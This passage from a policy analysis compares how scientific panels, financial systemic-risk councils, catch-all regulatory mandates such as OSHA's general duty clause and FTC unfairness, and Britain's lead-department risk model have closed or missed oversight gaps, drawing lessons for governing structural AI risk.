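Scientific panels and private evaluators don't answer to the officials whose work they might criticise, but they can't compel anyone to cooperate. The International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, brings together more than 100 experts to review research on the risks of advanced AI and on safeguards. Its second edition came out in February 2026. The report deliberately makes no policy recommendations, so it can describe a weakness in oversight but doesn't recommend that a particular government fix it.

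The United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI in August 2025. The panel must publish a yearly report that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. It covers only non-military AI, so the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic would fall outside its remit. These limits probably helped so many governments agree to the panel, which might not last long if it investigated its sponsors.

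Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, can examine particular systems in more detail, but they usually need the developer's permission, which can come with conditions. METR disclosed in August 2025 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its published report on GPT-5. Evaluators also study companies more than governments. They could test whether Fable's safeguards were weaker than its competitors', as the Commerce Department thought, but they have no right to see the department's reasons.

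Protect Democracy has no special expertise in testing models, but it can use the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone sue an agency for its records. METR and the scientific panels have no such legal tool for their usual work. The Act doesn't apply to AI companies, and its exemptions are widest for national security, where the American government has put most of its oversight of advanced models.

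## Have systemic-risk councils closed gaps in finance?

After the 2008 crisis, the United States, the European Union and Britain each created a systemic-risk council, a body of several regulators that looks for risks to the whole financial system that no single agency sees. The American council has more power over individual companies than the other two, but it last used that power in 2014. The British council has acted more often, mostly by changing rules for all banks at once.

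### What each supervisor saw before the crisis

Before 2008, supervisors mostly checked whether each firm could pay its own debts. A bank that had bought credit default swaps from AIG looked safer to its supervisor. Many banks relied on these swaps, but nobody was responsible for adding up what AIG had promised and checking whether it could pay everyone in the same month.

The Office of Thrift Supervision could examine all of AIG only because the group owned a savings bank. That bank had $1.1 billion in assets, according to testimony by the Office of Thrift Supervision (2010), while the group had about $1 trillion before the crisis. The office also pointed out that AIG's swaps unit was operating long before the office began supervising the group in 2000.

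Few people in Washington seem to have known that the office had this job. At a Senate hearing in March 2009, Senator Mel Martinez told its acting director, Scott Polakoff, that the senators had assumed AIG had no such regulator. Polakoff replied, "I'm the one," according to an NPR story carried by LAist. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the official inquiry into the crisis mainly blamed AIG's own risk management and the deregulation of swaps, but also criticised the company for choosing a weak federal regulator.

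Investment banks had an even looser arrangement, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervised the largest of them as whole groups only if they volunteered. Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers volunteered, and both collapsed in 2008. The SEC's chairman closed the programme that September, saying voluntary regulation did not work. The Congressional Research Service's *After Prudential, Are There Any Systemically Important Nonbanks?* notes that neither these two firms nor AIG generally faced effective group-wide safety regulation.

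### Three designs

Congress created the US Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the other nine voting members are the heads of eight financial agencies and an insurance expert appointed by the president. Stupak (2018), in *Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC)*, counts 14 duties in the law, including one to identify regulatory gaps that might matter to the whole financial system.

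The council can recommend stricter standards to an agency, which must either adopt them or explain in writing why it won't. Its much stronger power is to "designate" a financial company that isn't a bank, which puts the company under the Federal Reserve's supervision and stricter rules on capital, borrowing and risk management. Designation requires the votes of two-thirds of the members, including the chair, who is the Treasury secretary and so has a veto.

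The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) issues warnings and recommendations to governments, national authorities and EU bodies, but it can't designate anyone. Its recommendations are not legally binding, though the ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026) describes an "act or explain" rule that requires recipients to tell the EU's main institutions what they have done to comply.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can direct Britain's two main financial regulators, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority, to use certain tools, such as limits on mortgage lending. It also sets one of the banks' capital requirements itself.

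| | US council | European board | UK committee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chair | Treasury secretary | President of the European Central Bank | Governor of the Bank of England |
| Other voters | Mostly heads of federal agencies | Mostly national central bank governors | Bank of England officials, the head of the Financial Conduct Authority and outside experts |
| Strongest power | Puts a company under Federal Reserve supervision | Makes a recommendation that requires a reply | Orders regulators to use certain tools |
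| Staff | A small secretariat and a separate research office | A secretariat at the European Central Bank | Bank of England staff |

Dodd-Frank also tried to make the American council's members answerable by requiring each of them to state every year whether the government is taking all reasonable steps against systemic risk and, if not, what more it should do. In the Financial Stability Oversight Council's *2025 Annual Report* (2025), nine members signed the same paragraph, which recommends that the council and its agencies follow the report's recommendations, keep improving their monitoring and apply the law effectively. A legislator could hardly tell from this which agency was falling behind.

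### Four companies

The US council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential Financial in 2013, and MetLife in December 2014. GE Capital was General Electric's finance arm, and the others were mainly insurers. The council's reasoning was similar each time. If the company got into trouble, its creditors could lose money, and it might have to sell assets so fast that their prices fell for other investors too. A designation needs seven votes when all ten seats are filled, and Prudential's passed 7–2.

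None of the four is still under this supervision. Jeremy Kress, a law professor who supports designation, describes in *The Last SIFI* what happened to each of them. ("SIFI" stands for systemically important financial institution.)

| Company | Change in size after designation | How the designation ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GE Capital | Shrank by more than half | Council removed it in 2016 |
| AIG | Shrank by about 10% | Council removed it in 2017 |
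| MetLife | Shrank by nearly 20% | Court cancelled it in 2016; government dropped its appeal in January 2018 |
| Prudential | Assets grew by 17% | Council removed it in October 2018 |

Kress argues that the first three companies shrank or simplified themselves to escape designation. If so, designation worked rather well as a threat, since a company could avoid the extra rules by becoming less dangerous. However, General Electric's investors had wanted it to rely less on finance anyway, and AIG had been selling businesses since its bailout, so it is hard to tell how much the designations added.

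Prudential complained that its designation cost $135 million a year, which is small for a company with $832 billion in assets but enough to give it a reason to contest the designation. The company didn't shrink, and its derivatives grew by 37% and its repurchase agreements, a form of short-term borrowing, by 45%. In 2018 the council, by then made up mostly of President Trump's appointees, decided that earlier members had overestimated how many customers would cash in their policies in a crisis. Kress objects that part of the evidence for this came from AIG in 2008, when the federal rescue had reassured AIG's customers. The council acknowledged this weakness but still used the evidence.

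There was also a case for removing AIG's designation. One member of the Financial Stability Oversight Council who voted for removal wrote, in a statement on the council's website, that the company had shrunk and that the criteria for designation were weak enough to make the process arbitrary. GAO, Congress's auditor, had raised a similar concern. At a U.S. Senate hearing, the senator who had requested its study said it found that the process lacked transparency, accountability and a consistent method.

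### Why MetLife won in court

MetLife's case shows how difficult it is to prove in advance that one company endangers a whole system. The council spent 17 months on its final review, met the company's representatives 12 times and received more than 21,000 pages from it. Federal judge Rosemary Collyer still cancelled the council's decision, giving three main reasons in *MetLife, Inc. v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016).

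In assessing MetLife, the council had departed from its 2012 guidance, which listed six factors it would examine. Three of them, such as a company's size, would show how much damage its distress might do, and the other three, such as its debts, would show how vulnerable it was to distress. The council used all six to judge the damage MetLife's distress might do and declined to assess how likely that distress was. An agency may change its approach if it says so and gives good reasons, but the council insisted that it had changed nothing.

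The council had also promised to designate a company only if its distress could seriously damage the wider economy. To show this, it added up how much others could lose, including holders of $30.6 billion in one type of security. But it didn't estimate how much they actually would lose or subtract $48.7 billion of collateral from its total. Collyer wrote that this "summary of exposures and assets" was not a prediction.

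Finally, the council had refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. It couldn't have calculated the cost precisely, because the Federal Reserve had not yet written the rules for designated insurers. Collyer relied on a 2015 Supreme Court ruling that an environmental regulator should have considered costs before regulating power plants.

The council's position was defensible. The test in Dodd-Frank is whether a company's distress "could" threaten the financial system, and nobody can calculate the odds of a rare crisis with much confidence. Collyer accepted that MetLife was eligible for designation, and the government never got a ruling on its appeal, so the decision doesn't prove that such designations are impossible. The council might have won if it had openly changed its guidance first. But it lost even though the standard of review was supposed to favour the government.

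### Guidance that changes with the president

The council has rewritten its approach repeatedly. Three questions have divided its Democratic and Republican majorities:

| Guidance | Try to fix risky activities before designating a company? | Weigh costs against benefits? | Assess how likely the company is to get into trouble? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2023 | No | No | No |
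| 2026 proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Starting with activities rather than individual firms has some merit. If ten insurers all do something risky, designating only the largest leaves the other nine free to continue and gives them an advantage. But this approach depends on an existing agency that has authority over the activity and is willing to act.

The 2023 guidance made designation easier, but the council still designated no companies. By March 2026 it had gone more than a decade without a new designation, according to American Banker's *FSOC guidance sets 'very high' bar for nonbank designation*. The Council of Inspectors General on Financial Oversight's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council’s Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026) found that the committee in charge of designations did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter required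 quarterly meetings. Officials explained that they had no company to consider.

The auditors accepted this because two other committees had been monitoring risks and meeting regularly. The auditors suggested changing the charter to require meetings only when a company is under detailed review. They did not judge whether the 2023 guidance was good enough, because the council was about to replace it.

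Council members voted unanimously for the new proposal on 25 March 2026, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell (2026). It was still a proposal at the end of July. It would let the council designate a company only if the company threatened "severe damage" to the economy, a higher bar than in 2023 (Federal Register, 2026). It would also add a milder power to write to an agency about a risk and ask for a written plan by a deadline. This resembles Europe's "act or explain" rule and might be more useful than the designation power, which nobody uses.

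The council's idea of a threat has also changed. In December 2025 its chair, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, wrote that financial stability also requires economic growth, and that regulation can undermine stability by holding growth back. The council set up new working groups, including one on AI in finance, which will look for both risks and regulations that impede AI adoption. At the council's September 2026 meeting, three bank regulators described their efforts to simplify their rules, according to *Financial Stability Oversight Council Meets on Q3 Monitoring, Household Resilience* (2026).

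### Money market funds: a partial success

The council got its best result by pressuring another agency. Money market funds take investors' cash and lend it for short periods, and before the crisis they in effect promised that a share would always be worth a dollar. The day after Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, a large fund that had lent to Lehman announced that the fund's shares were worth 97 cents. Investors withdrew roughly $300 billion from similar funds within days, and the Treasury had to guarantee the industry.

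The SEC, which regulates money market funds, tightened some rules in 2010. But in August 2012 its chair, Mary Schapiro, abandoned a more ambitious plan because three of the five commissioners opposed it. That November the Financial Stability Oversight Council proposed its own recommendations, including letting share prices move with the value of a fund's investments. If the council had finalised them, the SEC would have had to adopt them or explain publicly why not. The SEC proposed new rules in June 2013 and adopted them the next year by a 3–2 vote.

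The council's pressure probably mattered, because the deadlocked SEC began moving again soon afterwards. Other influences included Schapiro's departure in December 2012 and a study by the SEC's own economists that answered some of the commissioners' questions.

The new rules required floating share prices for funds that served big investors and lent to companies. They also let these funds charge fees or block withdrawals when their easily sold assets ran low. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew about 30% of the money in publicly offered funds of this kind within two weeks, partly because they feared the funds would block withdrawals. The Federal Reserve had to step in again, and in 2023 the SEC ended the funds' power to block withdrawals under these rules. The council had got a reluctant agency to act, but the resulting rules hadn't solved the problem.

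### What Europe's board achieved without binding power

The ESRB's warnings about housing were evidently not enough on their own in most cases. In November 2016 it warned eight countries, including Austria, Sweden and the United Kingdom, that their housing markets or household debts could cause trouble. Three years later it judged that six of the eight had not done enough and sent them formal recommendations.

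Austria was not among the six, but in December 2021 the ESRB recommended that it make its voluntary limits on mortgage lending binding. The Austrian regulator did so in August 2022. Austria's own financial stability board had also called for binding limits, so the change can't be attributed to the ESRB alone. At about the same time as the Austrian recommendation, the ESRB recommended that Germany create a legal basis for limits tied to borrowers' incomes, but German legislators showed much less urgency.

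The board takes a long time to follow up on its recommendations. Its January 2026 compliance report covers a 2019 recommendation on sharing information about foreign banks' branches. Authorities had until the end of 2023 to reply, and the board later extended the deadline to June 2025. The board grades each recipient on a scale from fully compliant to non-compliant and accepts a good explanation for doing nothing. Outsiders can at least see from these grades who ignored the advice, which they can't see from the American council's joint statement. But a high grade shows only that an authority did what the board asked, and the advice might have been too weak.

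### What Britain's committee did with binding power

In July 2015 the UK committee used its power to give orders and directed the Prudential Regulation Authority to make the largest banks and building societies hold capital worth at least 3% of their total exposures, however safe those exposures seemed. The rule applied from January 2016. No bank could sue on the grounds that the committee had singled it out, and the committee didn't have to predict which bank would fail.

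In March 2020 the committee cut the countercyclical buffer from 1% to zero. This buffer is extra capital that banks build up in good times so that they can use it in bad ones. The committee expected the cut to support up to £190 billion of lending during the pandemic. The government was also guaranteeing business loans, so nobody can say how much of the lending that followed was due to the cut. But the committee could act within days, while the ESRB could only have recommended that another authority act.

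The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can give orders only to the two main regulators. In September 2022 British government bond prices fell sharply, and pension funds that had borrowed to invest in bonds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England bought £19.3 billion of bonds to stop the spiral. The committee knew of the risk because it had examined this kind of borrowing in 2018. But it could not give orders to the separate regulator that oversees pension schemes, and many of the investment funds involved were based in Ireland or Luxembourg.

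In March 2023 the committee recommended that the pensions regulator set a minimum level of resilience and be given a remit to consider financial stability. The regulator published guidance on resilience the next month. By then a recommendation was enough, because the crisis had removed most of the resistance.

### Banks that already had a supervisor

In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion in assets, failed after its customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in a day. Signature Bank followed two days later and First Republic in May. All three had federal supervisors with full authority over them, so they did not fall into a supervisory gap as AIG had.

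The main danger was also visible. Rising interest rates had reduced the value of banks' bonds, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits, reported about $620 billion of these unrealised losses at American banks at the end of 2022. The Federal Reserve's own review found that Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, and that supervisors had been too slow to force it to fix its problems. The review also blamed the weaker rules for mid-sized banks that were introduced after Congress passed a law in 2018.

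The US council could have publicly pressed the bank regulators to act sooner, but the regulators' heads sit on the council and would have had to criticise themselves. The episode shows that a council can't make up for a supervisor who sees a risk and hesitates. Councils may still be useful for their main purpose, which is to deal with risks that fall between agencies.

### Which features went with action?

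Some explanations fit the record better than others, but three councils are too few to establish which features matter, especially because Britain's financial system is simpler to oversee than America's or Europe's.

Having its own staff and data helps a council see risks. The American council's research office, the Office of Financial Research, began collecting data on a large, obscure part of the repurchase agreement market. This made more than $5 trillion of borrowing visible to regulators for the first time, according to the office's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report*. Levies on large financial companies fund the office, so it doesn't need Congress to vote it money each year.

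This funding did not protect the office from the administration's cuts. Its staff fell from 196 at the start of President Trump's second term to about 100 by March 2026, and it was aiming for 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis* (2026). The office has also closed a computing platform meant for joint analysis by all the council's agencies. The council's separate budget for 2027 is $9.3 million, barely more than the $8.8 million it proposed for 2017.

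Binding power made the clearest difference in Britain, where the committee could change the rules for every large bank without persuading a reluctant regulator. The American council also has a binding power, but it applies to one company at a time and can provoke a lawsuit. GAO told Congress in 2016 that the council might lack the tools to address risks across the system, and suggested that Congress consider changing the law. A year earlier, the International Monetary Fund had recommended giving each of the council's member agencies an explicit duty to protect financial stability. Without such a duty, an agency head who accepts short-term costs for the sake of the whole system may be neglecting the job Congress assigned.

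The chair's incentives matter most when the chair has a veto. The American Treasury secretary serves at the president's pleasure, while the central bankers who chair the other two bodies have eight-year terms. All four American designations came under President Obama, and the Trump administration dropped the MetLife appeal and released AIG and Prudential. But President Biden's Treasury secretary designated nobody either, so politics can't be the whole explanation. Losing the MetLife case in court probably made officials more cautious. Central bankers also have a conflict of interest, because if they find that bank supervision has failed, they may be criticising their own institution.

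Having something measurable to act on seems to help councils a great deal. The British committee could order a 3% minimum, and anyone could see when a money market fund's shares fell below a dollar. MetLife's threat to the economy, by contrast, was a forecast about a crisis that might never happen. Measurement wasn't enough in 2023, when regulators had the figures and still acted too slowly. But a vague goal also leaves officials free to decide what it means. Dodd-Frank never defined "financial stability", so Bessent could treat burdensome regulation as a threat to it. If a legislature told an AI council to prevent "structural risk" without defining it, the chair would have the same freedom.

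## Have catch-all mandates and named risk owners closed gaps?

Legislators can't list every danger in advance, so they sometimes give an agency a catch-all mandate, a broadly worded duty or power that extends to harms no specific rule covers. An agency with such a mandate can act on its own, whereas a systemic-risk council usually has to persuade another regulator. Some governments have instead written a long list of risks and named a department to own each one. Catch-all mandates have closed gaps, mostly where a single business could have prevented the harm. Named owners have done worst with risks that cross several departments, as structural AI risks generally do.

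### Workplace dangers without a rule

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces detailed standards on matters such as ladders and toxic chemicals. Where it has no standard, it can use the general duty clause of a 1970 law, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The D.C. Circuit's *SeaWorld of Florida, LLC v. Perez* (2014) lists four things that OSHA has to prove:

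1. an activity or condition in the workplace presented a hazard to an employee;
2. the employer or its industry recognised the hazard;
3. the hazard caused, or was likely to cause, death or serious physical harm;
4. a feasible measure would have eliminated the hazard or materially reduced it.

When OSHA writes a standard, it establishes once that a hazard exists, and then usually only has to show that an employer broke the rule. Under the general duty clause, it has to prove the hazard in every case, largely through expert witnesses. According to OSHA's *Heat Injury and Illness Prevention in Outdoor and Indoor Work Settings*, the agency can't require an employer to fix the problem until it has proved that the hazard exists.

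OSHA therefore uses the clause sparingly, as these figures from Safety+Health's *OSHA’s General Duty Clause* show.

| Fiscal year | Citations under the clause | Share of all violations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1979 | 3,816 | 2.7% |
| 1982 | 533 | Below 2.7% |
| 2010 | About 1,600 | Not given |
| 2018 | About 900 | About 1.5% |

Between 1979 and 1982 the number fell by 86%. Congress had not changed the clause, but Ronald Reagan had replaced Jimmy Carter as president.

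Heat is a good test of the clause because it is a common danger with no obvious threshold. A federal research institute recommended a heat standard in 1972, and OSHA proposed one in 2024. In between, OSHA relied mainly on the clause, issuing at least 348 heat citations from 1986 to 2023, or about nine a year. In April 2022 it began a national programme of heat inspections, and by late June 2024 it had carried out 5,038. Complaints, deaths and catastrophes prompted only about a quarter of them, so OSHA can evidently look for a danger before anyone is hurt. But the inspections led to 56 citations under the clause and 736 warning letters, which have no legal force. Many of the workplaces were presumably safe, but the number of letters suggests that OSHA often saw a danger it couldn't prove or didn't think worth a legal fight.

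Cases under the clause can be hard for OSHA to win. In 2012 a 60-year-old roofer suffered heat stroke on his first day on the job and later died. In 2019 the independent commission that hears employers' appeals cancelled OSHA's citation, partly because the heat index that day had not reached the "caution" level on the National Weather Service's chart. The commission complained that the clause had become a "gotcha" and a "catch all" that often left employers confused, according to the National Law Review.

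A catch-all may also reduce the pressure to write a proper rule. Eric Conn, a lawyer who defends employers, told Safety+Health that OSHA sometimes uses the clause in place of rulemaking. Richard Fairfax, a former head of enforcement at OSHA, replied that rules can take decades, and OSHA did take from 1990 to 2016 to update its standard on walking surfaces. Both seem to be right about heat. The clause gave workers some protection during those 52 years, but far less than a standard could have.

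### Killer whales and psychiatric patients

In 2010 a killer whale pulled the trainer Dawn Brancheau into a pool during a show at SeaWorld in Florida, and she drowned. OSHA had no standard for working with killer whales, so it used the general duty clause to argue that SeaWorld should have kept trainers behind barriers or at a safe distance during shows. An administrative judge reduced the proposed fine from $70,000 to $7,000, and in 2014 a federal appeals court upheld the citation by two votes to one.

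SeaWorld's precautions helped prove that it had recognised the danger. Tilikum had killed a trainer in Canada in 1991, and SeaWorld allowed only a few experienced trainers to work closely with him. It also kept detailed reports of incidents with its other whales. An AI developer's internal safety reports could likewise become evidence, which might discourage the developer from writing them.

The appeals court also noted that SeaWorld controlled its trainers' contact with the whales, unlike the company in an earlier case, which managed apartment buildings and couldn't prevent violence by residents. The same distinction would apply to a general duty on AI developers. A regulator could cite a developer for skipping a test, because the developer decides how long to test its own model, but the developer doesn't control the rivals it could fall behind while testing.

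The clause has worked better where another agency's authority overlaps with OSHA's. In February 2026 another appeals court upheld a $13,494 penalty against a Colorado psychiatric hospital whose patients had attacked staff. The hospital argued that the federal agency for Medicare and Medicaid already regulated safety there. The court ruled that OSHA could still protect employees because the other agency's role is to protect patients, as Hall Render's *Tenth Circuit Affirms OSHA Authority to Cite Health Care Employers* (2026) explains. OSHA began work on a standard for violence in health care in 2023 but had not proposed one by the ruling, according to Parker Poe's *Tenth Circuit Upholds OSHA Citation Against Hospital* (2026). Without the clause, the staff would probably have had no federal workplace regulator to protect them from this danger.

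Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, dissented in the SeaWorld case because he doubted that Congress had silently allowed OSHA to abolish familiar but dangerous sports and shows. In July 2025 OSHA, which had won the case, proposed to adopt his view. The Federal Register's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025) would stop applying the clause to dangers inseparable from certain professions, mostly in sport and entertainment. OSHA estimated that this would affect only about 1,500 employees. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank, opposed any such limit in its *EPI comment on OSHA’s “Interpretation of the General Duty Clause” proposed rule*.

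OSHA's leaders cited recent Supreme Court decisions when they chose to read the agency's mandate more narrowly, but no court had ordered them to do so. An AI developer could ask a friendly regulator for a similar exception by arguing that speed is inseparable from its business.

### What counts as unfair?

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in most industries. To prove that a practice is unfair, the FTC has to show that it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers. The FTC must also show that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

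This test can cover harms that are small for each of many people or very unlikely. Beales, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, gives an example of each. The pest-control company Orkin raised fees it had promised to keep fixed. The increase cost 207,000 customers only about $7 a year each but brought in more than $7.5 million. International Harvester failed to warn farmers that its tractors could spray burning fuel. The accident rate was below 0.001%, but the injuries were serious and a warning would have cost very little.

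Many structural risks also involve small harms to many people, or a small chance of a disaster. But the FTC would struggle to use the unfairness test against power concentration. If hospitals chose an AI supplier because it was the best, the supplier could argue that the hospitals were free to choose another and benefited from its quality. The harm from its growing power might also be too speculative to count as a likely injury.

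The FTC adopted this test after a looser one caused it problems. From 1964, it considered whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was immoral or unscrupulous, and whether it caused substantial injury. After the Supreme Court cited these criteria with apparent approval in 1972, the agency claimed that any one of them was enough. It could therefore call a practice unfair without showing that the practice did more harm than good.

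In 1978 the FTC considered banning all television advertising on programmes for children under eight, and advertising for the most sugary foods on programmes for under-12s. *The "kid vid" crusade* (Mnookin and Foote, 1980) describes unfairness as a standard with few legal precedents at the time. A newspaper editorial warned that the plan would turn the agency into a "great national nanny", and its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, later titled a lecture *Stoning the National Nanny* (1981). Beales recounts that Pertschuk also thought the FTC could use unfairness against polluters, tax cheats and employers of illegal immigrants.

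A Senate committee responded by voting 15–0 to restrict the FTC's authority, as reported in TIME's *Open Season on the FTC*. At one point Congress withheld funding and the agency closed for several days. In 1980 Congress barred the FTC from basing new advertising rules on unfairness. That December the FTC adopted the present three-part test for unfairness, which Congress wrote into law in 1994. Beales, who thinks the agency had deserved the criticism, says it then became too timid and hardly used its unfairness authority in the 1990s.

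Herrine (2021) disputes the account above in *The Folklore of Unfairness*, arguing that the FTC's plans were popular and that the businesses whose profits they threatened organised the backlash. In Herrine's account, later FTC leaders who distrusted regulation narrowed unfairness more than the 1980 test required. The disagreement matters for how broadly the FTC could use section 5 today. But on either account, the agency's broad legal mandate gave it little protection once a powerful industry had Congress on its side, and AI companies have plenty of money for lobbying.

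The FTC has since had more success by taking on one company at a time. In 2015 an appeals court allowed it to sue the hotel group Wyndham over poor data security, after hackers obtained the payment details of more than 619,000 customers. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters, and the company agreed to stop using the technology for five years. The FTC didn't need a new law in either case, but it acted after the harm, even though section 5 would have allowed it to act earlier.

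### Europe's safety net for products

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. Under its basic rule, businesses may sell consumers only safe products. If a more specific EU law covers some of a product's risks, the regulation applies to the rest.

The catch-all in the directive that it replaced once closed a gap. In the late 2000s people in several countries suffered painful skin reactions to sofas and shoes that contained dimethyl fumarate, a chemical that prevents mould. EU law already stopped European manufacturers from treating goods with it, but not importers from selling goods treated elsewhere. In March 2009 the European Commission used the directive to get these goods banned throughout the EU. The ban was temporary and the Commission had to keep renewing it, but it gave the EU time to write a permanent restriction under chemicals law, which replaced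 the ban in 2012.

The regulation puts more of the initial work on companies than the two American laws do. A manufacturer has to analyse a product's risks before selling it and keep the documents for inspectors. National authorities still need evidence that a product is dangerous before they can order a recall, but they don't have to wait for an injury. They can act even if the product meets the relevant standards.

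The regulation also covers some AI products. Manufacturers have to consider a product's ability to learn, where relevant, and the regulation's preamble treats mental health as part of health. The preamble to the AI Act calls the regulation a "safety net" for AI in products that the Act doesn't class as high-risk. An authority could perhaps use the regulation against a talking toy that encouraged children to hurt themselves. It is less clear whether a chatbot that doesn't come with a device counts as a product, and courts have had little time to decide what the regulation covers.

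The table compares the three mandates and applies them to two invented cases. In one, a developer rushes its tests and releases an unsafe model. In the other, a developer releases safe models but comes to dominate the market.

| | General duty clause | Section 5 (unfairness) | General Product Safety Regulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must prove what? | OSHA must prove the hazard and a feasible remedy | The FTC must prove an unavoidable injury that outweighs the benefits | The manufacturer must assess risks first; authorities need evidence of danger |
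| Can officials act before harm? | Yes, if death or serious harm is likely | Yes, if substantial injury is likely | Yes |
| Does it cover the unsafe model? | Only if it endangers the developer's employees | Yes, if it is likely to injure consumers | Only if it counts as a consumer product and threatens health or safety |
| Does it cover the dominant developer? | No | Probably not | No |

All three laws cover many causes of harm, but they protect only a particular group, either employees or consumers, from a fairly specific kind of harm. None of them fits a gradual change across a whole industry, such as shrinking safety margins.

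### How far can American agencies stretch an old law?

US agencies now have less room to use broad mandates, even when they want to. In 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency adopted a plan to cut carbon emissions, partly by shifting electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar power. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Clean Air Act didn't clearly authorise this shift. The court applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. Earlier that year it had blocked OSHA's requirement that large employers make their staff get vaccinated against Covid-19 or take regular tests.

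*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also affects less dramatic decisions. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. LawAI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (2024) illustrates this with a law on "small electric motors". The Department of Energy applied it to motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers objected that anything over one horsepower wasn't small. The court sided with the department because its reading was reasonable. Since *Loper Bright*, judges have to determine the best reading themselves.

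Later rulings show both limits. In August 2024 a federal court in Texas struck down the FTC's ban on most noncompete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. The FTC had based the ban on the part of section 5 about unfair competition. It abandoned its appeal in 2025. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that an emergency law allowing the president to "regulate" imports did not authorize tariffs. That July an appeals court struck down an OSHA rule that required employers to record work-related mental illnesses, although the law mentions "illnesses". The court interpreted the law independently, as Beveridge & Diamond's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* explains.

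Courts have upheld some broad powers. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a loosely worded law that lets the Federal Communications Commission charge telephone companies to subsidise services in places such as rural areas. The citation against the Colorado hospital also survived, almost two years after *Loper Bright*. The scale of an agency's action seems to matter at least as much as the vagueness of the law, and fining one hospital is a smaller action than imposing a rule on a whole industry.

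A remedy for racing among AI developers has to cover all the main ones at once, but an American agency that relied on an old law's general safety power to slow the whole industry would probably lose in court. Temporary action against one company may end before a court rules on it, as happened when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models.

*Loper Bright* still allows Congress to delegate broad choices if it does so explicitly. LawAI suggests, for example, that a law could give the Commerce Department discretion to define "frontier model". Judges would then check whether the department had stayed within that discretion, even if they would have chosen a different definition. But this requires a new law, and the main advantage of a catch-all mandate is that an agency can use it without waiting for one.

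### An owner for every risk

Britain relies partly on naming an owner for each risk in advance. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, oversees a classified assessment of the main risks to the country and publishes a shorter version, the National Risk Register. Each risk has a lead department that is responsible for assessing it, planning for it and usually leading the response. For example, the health department leads on pandemics and the environment department on flooding.

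Lead departments know their subjects better than a small central team could, and Parliament knows which minister to question. Naming a lead can also stop departments from waiting for each other to act. But a department gains no new powers or money by becoming the lead, and it may neglect a risk when managing it conflicts with its other work, as the Coast Guard did after 2001.

Covid-19 also showed that a risk can have a named owner even though nobody owns many of its consequences. The health department had planned mainly for influenza, and the pandemic also closed schools, courts and much of the economy. In 2021 the National Audit Office found that the education department had no plan for disruption to schools on that scale.

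In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (December 2021), a House of Lords committee criticised the government's risk planning as too secretive and centralised, and said it paid too little attention to long-term risks and to how one crisis can set off another. The committee wanted better scrutiny of departments' plans. Its main proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience led by a government chief risk officer, who could challenge departments from outside.

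The government replied in March 2022 that it was already reforming the system and preparing a resilience strategy. It didn't commit to the proposed office or chief risk officer, and it kept the system of lead departments. The strategy, published in December 2022, created a head of resilience in the Cabinet Office and promised Parliament a yearly statement on risk. These changes made it easier to ask questions, but an official inside the government is a weaker check than the independent scrutiny the committee wanted.

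The public inquiry into Covid-19 went further in July 2024, recommending that the government abolish the lead-department model for emergencies that affect the whole of society and put the Cabinet Office in charge of preparing for them. In January 2025 the government agreed to strengthen the Cabinet Office's role but again kept lead departments. This compromise is defensible, since the Cabinet Office can't know as much about viruses as the health department. But Britain still depends on a model that two official reviews found inadequate for the most complex risks.

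### Where AI appears in Britain's risk lists

The 2023 National Risk Register described AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that gradually weakens the economy, society or national security. It listed increased disinformation and reduced economic competitiveness as possible effects. The 2025 register covers 89 acute risks, such as floods and terrorist attacks. AI could make several of these worse but has no separate entry. The government moved chronic risks to a new document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025. AI is one of the subjects its 26 risks cover.

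The division makes sense, because dependence on AI grows gradually. But lead departments have their clearest job in an emergency, when ministers meet and someone has to take charge, and a company can gain power for ten years without causing one. An entry in the analysis may lead officials to discuss the problem, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to solve it or set a point at which they must act.

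In practice the technology department leads on AI. It is responsible for the AI Security Institute, but it is also trying to attract AI companies and speed up the use of AI in Britain. It may therefore hesitate to warn that companies investing in the country are becoming too powerful, and it would be even less likely to criticise its own failure to regulate them.

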